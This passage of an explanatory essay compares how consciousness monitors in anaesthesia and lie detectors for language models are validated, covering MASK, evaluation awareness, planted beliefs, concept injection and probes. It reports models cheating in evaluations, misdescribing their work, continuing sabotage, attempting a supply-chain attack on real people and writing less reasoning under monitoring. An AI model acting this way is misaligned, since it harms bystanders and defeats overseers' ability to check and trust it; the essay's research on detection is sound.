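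In *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, an anaesthetist who writes as higherplaneofanesthesia doubts that this discredits the bispectral index. The ten volunteers' median readings were 66 with one relaxant and 73 with the other, above the range for anaesthesia. When another researcher reverse-engineered the formula, it did not appear to be designed to use muscle signals. In patients already anaesthetised to an index of 40 to 50, a relaxant made little difference to the reading.

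The medians do mean that many readings would have given an attentive anaesthetist some warning. The other two points are weaker. A formula that scores fast activity higher will respond to muscle whether or not its designers intended it, because muscle signals overlap with the faster part of the EEG. And deeply anaesthetised people presumably have little muscle activity left for a relaxant to remove. A relaxant can also cause the opposite error, a reading that is too high. In *Suxamethonium induces a prompt increase in the bispectral index*, Choi, Na and colleagues (2017) noticed the index jump as patients were going under, just after they injected a relaxant that makes muscles twitch before it paralyses them.

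Halder and colleagues extended the test from commercial monitors to measures that consciousness researchers use, and added the comparison that the earlier experiments lacked. They analysed recordings made by a laboratory in Adelaide between 2006 and 2008. Four of the ten volunteers could not tolerate an airway device in the throat while awake. The other six lay with their eyes closed in three states: awake, awake and paralysed, and sedated with propofol while still paralysed. They could communicate with a cuffed forearm for up to 18 minutes of the paralysis.

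A measure of awareness should give the same reading in an awake person whether or not they are paralysed, because only the muscles differ. The reading should change between waking paralysis and sedation, even though the muscles are inactive in both.

For each measure, Halder and colleagues trained a classifier on five-second stretches of EEG from five of the six volunteers, recorded during ordinary wakefulness and sedation. They then tested it on the sixth volunteer, adding the EEG from waking paralysis, and repeated the process until each volunteer had been tested. Several measures distinguished ordinary wakefulness from sedation almost perfectly. The table shows how the measures performed on waking paralysis, which was not in the training data.

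| Measure | Awake, paralysed segments classified as aware |
|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 0% |
| Gamma power (26 to 45 Hz) | 1% |
| Permutation entropy | 3% |
| Spectral edge frequency | 4% |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity, beta band only | 64% |
| Alpha power (8 to 13 Hz) | 93% |

Complexity averaged 0.84 in ordinary wakefulness, 0.62 in waking paralysis and 0.55 under sedation. A cutoff halfway between the two states used for training would be about 0.70, which puts the paralysed volunteers on the wrong side. Irregular bursts of muscle activity make a signal harder to compress, and complexity fell most at the electrodes nearest the large muscles. (The perturbational complexity index uses the same compression method. Halder and colleagues think that muscle probably affects it less, but they did not test it.)

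The volunteers were awake, doing mental tasks and signalling with one hand, so a measure that classified them as unaware was wrong about awareness. This is true even if paralysis changes the brain as well as the muscles and the measure detected that change.

With only six people, the 95% intervals are wide, reaching 39% for complexity's 0% and running from 44% to 97% for alpha power's 93%. The evidence for the failures is stronger than the evidence for the success, because complexity fell in all six people. No one could confirm that the sedated volunteers were unconscious, because the cuff was off by then. They remembered nothing afterwards, but propofol impairs memory.

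Alpha power was almost the same in the two waking states and higher under propofol, which commonly strengthens alpha waves. A detector that responded only to propofol, and not to awareness, would have produced the same result. Halder and colleagues warn against generalising to other drugs, because xenon has inconsistent effects on alpha waves and some patients on common anaesthetic gases show none. The three patients who answered commands while showing strong frontal alpha and delta waves are a more direct warning, because they were aware even though the anaesthetic's signature was present.

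### Checking one monitor against another

Attaching two monitors to the same patient is much easier. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with 93 surgical patients in *Comparison of the Cortical Activity Index and Bispectral Index During General Anesthesia*, to evaluate a newer index from a Korean company. They had set a required average within-patient correlation of 0.85 in advance, but found 0.778. They say that the bispectral index was a convenient comparator rather than a gold standard, and that the result can't show which index is closer to the truth.

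A higher correlation would not have shown much either. Over a whole operation, patients go from awake to anaesthetised and back, so anything that follows that course, including the dose of anaesthetic, will correlate with the bispectral index. During the surgery itself, when patients' state changed little, the pooled correlation was only 0.415. That figure is rough because Sung and colleagues had only three scheduled readings in that period.

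When the breathing tube was inserted, the bispectral index jumped by ten points or more in 73% of patients, and the newer index did so in 19%. The newer index may have failed to detect a brief arousal, or it may have been unaffected by muscle or electrical noise that raised the bispectral index. In the second case, it received a lower score for performing better.

The recordings of awake, paralysed volunteers show that agreement between monitors can be misleading. Entropy fell below 60 in 17 of the 19 trials and Conox in 15, so both fell below 60 in at least 13. Someone who had only the readings from those trials would have thought each monitor confirmed the other.

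### Judging a monitor by what patients remember

The large clinical trials used recall as their endpoint because patients can report it, nobody disputes that it matters, and researchers can assign monitoring at random. In the B-Aware trial of 2,463 patients at high risk of waking, two patients monitored with the bispectral index remembered being awake, compared with 11 under routine care. Two later trials, B-Unaware and BAG-RECALL, found no advantage for the index over an alarm that sounds when the patient is breathing out too little anaesthetic gas.

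B-Aware is good evidence that the monitor can prevent memories of surgery in such patients, but weak evidence that it detects consciousness. A detector of memory formation would have worked as well, and so might any device that made anaesthetists pay closer attention to the dose. All 27 women who answered Russell's commands would have counted as successes in such a trial, because none remembered the operation. Recall is also rare. Halder and colleagues cite an estimate of one patient in about 900, so the result of even a large trial may depend on a handful of cases.

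Berger-Estilita, Absalom and Gelb (2026), in *Making brain monitoring routine*, think that critics hold the monitors to the wrong standard. They want routine EEG monitoring to guide dosing, chiefly to avoid giving too much, and they question whether a forgotten response to a command corresponds to any harm that patients care about. The paralysis experiments are a manageable problem for the claim that the index tracks the drug's effect on the brain, but they are much more damaging to the claim that a low number means the patient is not awake. Whether forgotten pain matters is an ethical question, and using recall as the endpoint implicitly treats such pain as unimportant.

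### The value of cases that break the link

People who are conscious ordinarily also have active muscles, a brain free of anaesthetic and a functioning memory, so testing a monitor on ordinary cases can't show whether it detects consciousness or one of the others. Suppose a consciousness detector and a muscle-activity detector would each classify an ordinary awake person correctly 95% of the time. A thousand correct classifications would then give no evidence about which kind of detector the monitor is. If the person is awake but paralysed, the consciousness detector might still be right 95% of the time and the muscle detector only 5%. A single correct classification would then be 19 times as likely from a consciousness detector as from a muscle detector.

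Each unusual case excludes only the rivals that it separates from consciousness.

| Case | Conscious | Muscles active | Anaesthetic present | Remembered later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake and moving | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Awake and paralysed | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Answers commands during surgery | Yes | Only in one forearm | Yes | Rarely |
| Anaesthetised and paralysed, no response | Probably not | No | Yes | Rarely |

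Testing on awake, paralysed volunteers reveals whether a monitor is only detecting muscle activity, but not whether it is only detecting anaesthetic, which is why alpha power did so well. Testing on patients who answer commands during surgery reveals whether a monitor is only detecting muscle activity, anaesthetic or memory. These patients are the best test cases available for a monitor meant to detect awareness in the operating theatre, provided that they confirm each response by answering a second command.

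Such cases are useful only because their labels don't come from the monitor being tested. A paralysed volunteer with one working hand can still answer, unlike people in a no-report experiment. Schuller's group has also shown that a recording from such a person can test monitors developed after the experiment. Gaskell and colleagues recorded only six patients who responded under anaesthesia, but replaying those six recordings to each new monitor would be a harder test than recording another thousand people who are awake and moving.

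## Producing AI lies whose label is known

To test a lie detector for language models, developers need transcripts in which they know, without using the detector, that the model was lying. They can easily make a model say false things, but it is much harder to show that any of these statements is a lie.

### From a false statement to a lie

A model may say something false without lying, for example that a politician is still in office because its training data ended before the election. To call a false statement a lie, researchers have to claim that the model believed something else. Strategic deception also requires them to claim that the model was trying to create a false belief in order to achieve some further goal.

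Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, describe a model trained to always say that the sky is green. They do not count it as deceptive, because it would say the same thing regardless of what it thought other people believed. A deceiver's behaviour depends on how it expects its audience to react.

Beliefs and aims are hard to infer separately. Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a model to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behavior, but such predictions also depend on what the model wants. We can infer from a dog's digging that it expects to find food because we can safely assume that it wants food. We can't assume a language model's aims as safely. A chatbot also does little except talk. If an engineer says that a bridge is safe but takes a longer route to avoid it, the detour suggests what the engineer really thinks. When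 a chatbot calls the bridge safe in one conversation and unsafe in another, we have no such action to help us tell which statement it believes.

### Asking twice

The usual way to label lies is to ask the model the same thing in two settings. The best-known example is the MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025. It works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers choose a proposition, such as "the church staff know about the rodents".
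2. They ask the model about it neutrally, in several wordings, and treat a consistent answer as its belief. (In one part of the benchmark, the prompt states the fact, and they assume that the model believes it.)
3. They put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else, and ask again.
4. Another model compares the answer with the belief. If they contradict each other, the answer counts as a lie.

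This comparison does not depend on what is true, so a model that repeats a sincere mistake is not labeled as lying. That is an advantage over the test on Qwen3's answers, which a fact-checker could pass. But the procedure assumes that the model has the same belief in both settings and speaks for itself in each.

MASK also checks only one proposition. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a model playing a church's assistant admitted that the staff knew about the rodents, but then invented a pest-control company and claimed that the animals stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK labelled the answer honest. When Smith and colleagues had another model read whole transcripts and judge whether they contained lies, its verdicts often conflicted with MASK's labels, even where the prompt contained all the relevant facts. Using those verdicts as the labels instead would have given the judging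 model a score of 100% by definition.

These errors matter more for testing a detector, which requires each label to be right, than for MASK's original purpose of comparing how often different models lie. When researchers reviewed the labels in a study of AI lie detectors in August 2026, they changed about a quarter of them.

### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Even a genuine contradiction may not be a lie, because the model may have acted on a conditioned reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which led to the rewarded decisions without triggering the penalty. It may have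 been hiding its reasons, or it may only have learned to write harshly about some nationalities, much as an opossum plays dead without reasoning about what the predator thinks. Researchers could try to distinguish the two by telling the model that nobody objects to mentions of nationality. If it still hinted at nationality instead of mentioning it openly, a reflex would be the better explanation.

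The model may also be playing a role. One MASK prompt casts it as a secret service agent guarding classified documents after an incident that nobody else knows about. The President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. MASK counts the answer as dishonest, although an actor speaking a character's lines isn't deceiving anyone.

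Smith and colleagues tested whether models rate such scenarios as believable. They showed several Google models the system prompts (the instructions that set up a conversation) from MASK and asked whether each prompt was likely to appear in real use. For comparison, they included prompts that real developers had written. The larger and newer models generally rated most of the MASK prompts as implausible. All the models except Gemma, a smaller one, rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than the developers' prompts.

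Asking the models whether a prompt was realistic may have made them more likely to say it wasn't, so Smith and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who wrote each prompt. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones. This is better evidence because the question doesn't mention realism. But the guesses don't show whether the model was treating the scenario as fiction when it reassured the President, since a model might identify a story as fiction only when asked.

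The third possibility is that the prompt changed what the model believed. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, a rival company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, so comparing this answer with the one it gives under normal conditions would have labelled the claim a lie. After a MASK scenario, Gemini nearly always returned to its usual identity when told to stop roleplaying and describe itself. After the Qwen prompt, it kept claiming to be Qwen unless the researchers presented strong evidence against it or used something close to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's training). They concluded that Gemini had probably come to believe the prompt, which would make its answer an honest mistake.

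The paper argues that Gemini was not just obeying its instructions, because the effect disappeared when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". That comparison isn't decisive, because an obedient model told to pretend would naturally stop when told that the pretending was over, while a model told simply that it is Qwen would have no pretence to drop. A committed liar would also have held out under questioning, as a sincere believer would.

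One possible reply to the objection about roles is that a language model may have no "real" self distinct from the role it is playing. On this view, training has made the helpful assistant the most likely character, but the model can produce others almost as easily. Safety then depends on whether the model would drop a deceitful role once someone could really get hurt. An actor would, but recent evidence gives less reason to expect this of models.

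### Models that suspect a test

Smith and colleagues worried about scenarios that look artificial, and some newer models suspect a test almost every time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its recent findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

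Suppose a benchmark built from such a test contains 100 lies, and the model is as likely to suspect a test when it lies as when it doesn't. Then only four of the lies come from cases where it didn't suspect a test. A detector could miss all four and still have a sensitivity of 96%, so the benchmark would provide almost no evidence about lies told by an unsuspecting model.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested also makes it unclear whom it is trying to deceive. If it thinks the President is fictional, it is not trying to mislead him. But if it hides a dangerous ability because it thinks evaluators are watching and wants them to release the model, its suspicion is part of a real deception. The thought "this may be a test" can therefore be a reason to remove a lie label or to apply one, depending on whom the model is trying to deceive.

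The honest cases have a different problem, because a model may be honest only when it suspects a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a coding task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work as very tentative, and the line may have worked partly as a hint to behave well. But if the effect is real, an "honest" label can be correct for a test transcript and still poorly predict what the model does elsewhere.

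A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on the idea. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, a judge scored the model as treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% figure also comes from another detector of a hidden property, which would itself need to be validated.

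We also cannot assume that a model believes it is in a simulation just because it says it suspects so. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches people through software they rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on inadequate grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

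If we ask twice, we would take the model's direct answer as its belief, but its reasoning during the attack suggests it believed the opposite. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That is sensible for deciding whether a model is safe, but it does not provide a label for a lie detector, because the model may have been making excuses or may have believed its own bad argument.

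### Labels from written reasoning

If a model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. Labelling deception this way assumes that any deception worth detecting appears in the text. In November 2025, Smith and colleagues expected this assumption to become less reliable, but thought it reasonable for the models of the time, which struggled to carry out complicated plans without writing them down.

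Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without any written working, using the time a strong competition student would need. As 凤凰网科技 reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model had got beyond about six. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected. Solving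 mathematics problems without written working is not the same as scheming without it, but it is no longer safe to assume that a model must write down a complicated plan.

Written reasoning can still supply good examples of deception. In another set of tests, UK AISI gave models a task history that already contained reasoning about sabotage, and examined the cases in which they continued the sabotage. In 65% of these cases, Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning did not match how it presented its work. The rate was 5% to 8% for two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A transcript in which a model reasons about sabotage and then describes the work as harmless is about as clear an example as this method can produce. But all the models could distinguish these scenarios from real use when asked, so the doubts about tests remain.

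These labels mark unspoken deception as honest, so researchers can use them to estimate a detector's sensitivity to deception that the model states explicitly, but not its specificity.

### Known falsehoods

Researchers could instead try to detect any statement that the model believes to be false, which does not require establishing what the model wants. They can produce such statements far more easily than strategic deception. After a suspicious action, investigators could also ask the model why it acted that way and run such a detector on its answers.

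Some researchers who build lie detectors are optimistic about this approach, though they admit that progress has been slow. They argue that, for many factual statements, whether the model believes them can be measured. In their view, if a model gives the same answer however the question is worded, relies on that answer in other reasoning and defends it when challenged, there is little room to dispute that the model believes it.

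Smith and colleagues reply that the old problems remain, because prompts can still change a model's beliefs and it is unclear whether a sentence in a story counts as a falsehood. A detector of known falsehoods would also miss a model that misleads by choosing which facts to include, as the loan model could have done in every summary without writing a false sentence.

Giving a model a reason to lie about an ordinary fact, such as the boiling point of water, probably doesn't change what it believes about that fact. The model's beliefs about its own identity, goals and circumstances depend more on the prompt, so we can be less confident that they stay the same. Unfortunately, a model that was scheming against its developers would have the most reason to lie about these things.

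### Cheating that nobody planned

AI agents sometimes cheat without any encouragement, and a log records what they did. If an agent then denies cheating, researchers can check the denial against the log. This avoids contrived scenarios, but it assumes that researchers can find such cases and that the agent knew it was breaking a rule.

UK AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own cybersecurity evaluations. It refined the monitor to reduce false alarms, and used examples that people had found by hand to estimate how many cases of cheating it missed. In one case, staff had accidentally set up an impossible task. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, and set off a security alert.

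According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked afterwards, and they described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Often they acknowledged the action but presented it as permitted. That might be a lie or a sincere and convenient reading of the rules. The log shows what the model did, but not whether it thought the action was forbidden.

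In a case that depends less on interpretation, peralice found that the numbers Fable 5.2 gave when describing its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and that the differences materially changed what the code did. A single mismatch could be a slip, but over many runs, slips should make the solutions look worse about as often as better. If nearly all the errors made the solutions look better, carelessness would be a poor explanation, although training could have produced a habit of overclaiming without any intent to deceive.

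Cases that a monitor finds are also a biased sample, because they exclude every lie the monitor misses. Researchers who test a new detector only on those cases repeat the mistake of the polygraph studies that relied on confessions.

### Games in which the truth is on record

In games such as poker or Werewolf, the software records every player's cards or role. Smith and colleagues suggest using such games to test lie detectors without labelling individual statements. Two equally good players should each win half the time. If one of them gets a lie detector and then wins more often, the detector must be providing useful information.

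That information may not be about lying. In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the werewolf team and have to hide it. Suppose werewolves make 50 of 200 statements and lie in 40 of them, while villagers make 150 and lie in 15. A detector that flagged everything a werewolf said would catch 40 of the 55 lies (73%) and clear 135 of the 145 true statements (93%). It would help win many games even though it detected only the player's role. Researchers could check for this by testing whether the detector can separate a werewolf's lies from the same werewolf's true statements, or by testing it on a game in which everyone has reason to bluff.

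Models may also need to plan their lies in writing, and an opponent that can read the plan hardly needs a detector. The rules allow bluffing, so a detector that works on bluffs might not work on a model that is betraying its user.

Even so, games were among the more popular proposals when about 25 researchers met in San Francisco in February 2026 at a workshop hosted by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), FAR.AI's account of the discussion, reports that participants agreed almost unanimously that any serious paper on detecting deception must explain how it establishes the ground truth. The group that ranked test designs gave low marks to transcripts of models simply told to lie. It most favoured a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task and another team, which may question the model, tries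 to catch it.

### Planting a belief or an objective

The favoured contest relies on subjects whose secret motives are known exactly to the researchers, which the human sciences mostly lack. A polygraph researcher can ask a volunteer to commit a mock crime, but cannot give someone such a motive. AI researchers can try to give a model one by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen material.

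Simple versions only train the model to respond to a trigger. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably not trying to mislead her. A more ambitious method is to plant a false belief. Researchers generate many documents from an imaginary world in which a false claim is true, then train the model on them. In 2025, Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested whether such beliefs were real. They checked whether the model used the claim when reasoning about distantly related questions, whether it defended the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represented the claim in the same way as ordinary knowledge. Plausible claims often passed. But the model tended to abandon claims under challenge if they contradicted basic knowledge of the world, and its activations represented those claims differently from ordinary knowledge.

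Researchers can also train a model to keep a secret. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models that act on an assumption about the user's sex but do not reveal it when asked. This design is better than one where the secret appears only in answers to direct questions, because the assumption's effect on other answers shows that the model still holds it.

In an Anthropic experiment published in March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a model. They first trained it on documents describing 52 supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, which 47 separately learned habits would not explain. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model.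 Three found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not.

The five untrained biases are the most valuable part of this design because they could have shown that the planting had failed. Without such a check, the label records only what the researchers meant to plant. Smith and colleagues point out that confirming a planted belief requires the same methods as confirming any other belief. Asking the model becomes less informative the more thoroughly researchers train it to conceal the belief.

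### Planting a concept

Fine-tuning changes a model permanently, but researchers can also alter its activations temporarily and ask whether it detects the change. In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic described such experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's activations as it processed a request about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words, leaving a pattern that roughly represented the concept. Then, in an unrelated conversation, he told the model that he might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations.

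The researcher knows the label because they decide whether to inject a concept. Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and point in the network. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

Adding a pattern for bread makes a model more likely to talk about bread, so naming the concept is weak evidence that the model detected anything. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the concept. He also asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, to check that injections did not simply make the model say yes to everything.

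Another of his experiments is closer to lying. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's previous answer and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into its earlier activations, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. Injecting a concept can therefore change what a model sincerely reports about its own intentions, so asking a model what it meant may be an unreliable way to label lies.

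Later results are mixed. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) got the same 20% from a much smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, but its performance collapsed when they changed the question, for example by offering a choice of concepts. The model was better at judging an injection's strength, with up to 70% accuracy compared with 25% by chance. In 2026 Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that large open models could often tell that something had happened without being able to say what, and tended to guess common words such as "apple". These models may be detecting a disturbance rather than the thought itself.

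### Whether planted states resemble natural ones

A detector validated on planted lies is useful only if it responds in the same way to lies that the model came to tell by itself:

P(flagged | planted lie) = P(flagged | natural lie).

This step resembles applying a cutoff from healthy sleepers to patients with brain injuries, and it can fail for similar reasons. An injected concept arrives suddenly, from outside and often at unusual strength, so a model that detects it may still fail to detect its own thoughts. Fine-tuning can also leave traces. In 2025 Julian Minder and colleagues compared models before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that the difference in their activations, even on unrelated text, often revealed the subject of the training. A detector could score well by recognising these traces instead of lies.

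Researchers can test whether a detector is reacting to narrow training rather than to lies by running it on a control model that has had equally narrow training but has nothing to hide. If the detector flags the control's true statements, it is probably reacting to the training. The experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues partly provides this control, since its two models deny the same hidden goal in identical words and only one is lying. Mixing the planted material with ordinary training data makes the traces of narrow training fainter, though it may also weaken the planted belief.

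A natural deceiver might work differently from a planted one, and this is harder to rule out. A model that learned to deceive over months of training, because deception was rewarded, may have no single internal state that corresponds to its lie. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack without representing it anywhere, because it runs a new search for each move. The agents that misdescribed their own code can help test this possibility, since nobody planted anything in them. If a detector trained on planted lies also flagged those descriptions, but not honest errors of the same size, the two kinds of lie would probably have something in common. If it flagged neither, the cause might be a difference between planted and natural lies, or the agents might not have been lying.

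## Testing AI lie detectors on kinds of lie they were not trained on

Researchers still have few examples of models lying without being made to, but they can deliberately produce several kinds of lie, train a detector on some kinds, and test it on the others. A detector that also works on those has probably learned something more general than the quirks of one dataset.

### How a probe works

Many of these detectors are linear probes. As a language model processes a piece of text, each of its layers holds a list of several thousand numbers, the activations h₁, h₂ and so on. A probe turns the list into a single score:

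P(lie) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers run labelled lies and honest answers through the model, record the activations at one layer, and adjust the weights w and the constant b until the scores fit the labels. They then test the probe on examples they held back.

A lie detector's high score on a dataset shows only that some feature of the activations differs between the lies and the honest answers in that dataset. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about one subject, such as geography, perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But every lie followed an invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected only the fiction game would have done equally well, and the paper acknowledges that its probe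 may have learned to recognise the template.

### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what a model knows without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the model's activations for both versions. To remove the difference between the two words themselves, it subtracts the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version and does the same for "No". It then trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimising

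[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always answered 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term penalises uncertain answers. The second term is 0.25 for answers of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for answers of 0.9 and 0.1.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, Burns and colleagues' method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They also tried to mislead the models by starting prompts with wrongly answered questions. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy on that model stayed above 80%. The method seemed able to recover the answer a model internally represented as true, even when the model's output was different.

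However, the formula doesn't refer to truth, so any feature that flips between the two versions satisfies it. Suppose a random word, "banana" or "shed", follows each question, and let f be 1 for "banana" and 0 for "shed". A probe could set p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f. The first term is then (f − f)², which is zero, and the second is zero because either f or 1 − f is always 0. This probe scores as well as a perfect truth detector, even though its output doesn't depend on which answer is true.

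Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this for every yes-or-no feature of the questions. The proof doesn't show which feature a probe will find in practice, so they also ran the experiment. They added "banana" or "shed" to film reviews and used contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods to classify the reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy dropped to 50%, and many of the probes separated the two words perfectly instead. When the prompt gave the opinion of an expert called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion and not the tone of the review. (They may only have been checking whether the word for her opinion matched the word in the answer.)

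Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found a similar failure with plain sentences and their negations. The probes had a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the model's last layer, the probes gave sentences without a negation an average probability of being true of 0.97 and negated ones 0.035, although about half of each were true. The probes were detecting the word "not", which the subtraction step was supposed to prevent.

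Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes on labeled true and false statements about subjects such as animals and cities, but the labels did not make the probes generalize reliably. One probe classified scientific facts with 83% accuracy but negated versions of such facts with only 41%. Training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53%.

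The unlabelled method may find features that behave like truth but are not the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that these are few enough for researchers to list and rule out, because predicting internet text requires a model to represent what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs are roughly consistent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a follow-up, likewise notes that once the difference in wording is removed, the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge.

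### Probes for the intention to deceive

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues returned to using labels, but their labels marked which instruction the model had been given. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and then a statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal" is presented as its own words. The probe learns to tell which instruction came before the statement. Because the statement is the same in both cases, checking whether it is true would not help. The researchers also leave out the last five tokens (short pieces of text), so the probe sees only activations from before the sentence reveals whether it is true.

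Although its training examples were simple, the probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation. These results are much better evidence that the probe detects deception than a high score on more examples like the training ones would be.

The false-alarm figures were less reliable. The original work reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute. Their paper, *Did you lie?*, reports that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe scores a whole answer by averaging its token scores. With a corrected threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in one role-playing test. The original threshold was presumably too low and would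 have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers. Natarajan and colleagues also cite later work in which such probes often flagged fiction and harmless role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model. The resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.984 for lies the prompt had asked for but 0.518 for deliberate underperformance. On one set of questions from the MASK benchmark its AUROC was 0.374, so it usually scored honest answers above lies. Probes trained on examples from the test sets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets.

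Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025. It tests lie detectors on kinds of lie they were not trained on, varying why the model lies and what it lies about. They found that several detectors were close to chance in many of its settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four of these settings with the open model Mistral Small. Some probes read the model's activations during its answer, and others read them after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the reply "No" already filled in. The table shows the AUROCs for one layer.

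| Kind of lie | Answer probe, trained on other data | Follow-up probe, trained on other data | Follow-up probe, trained on this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading the user of a falsehood | 0.76 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's sex | 0.40 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.94 |

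The last column shows that the activations contained enough information to separate lies from honest answers within each setting, but not that the information was about lying. In the bottom row, for example, every lie is a denial, so a detector of denials might have scored just as well. Similarly, the 0.14 could have arisen because the probe had learned to treat modest or cautious answers as honest, which would make it rank false denials as more honest than truthful claims to know.

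### Larger models and trained liars

Most early tests used models that are now small or old. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested detectors on 31 models with downloadable weights, the largest with about a trillion parameters. Prompts told the models to lie about trivia they had answered correctly when asked neutrally. All the detectors tended to do better on more capable models. On Kimi K2.6, one of the most capable, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.84. There is less evidence about closed models. Cooney and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rowan Wang and colleagues in which similar probes performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

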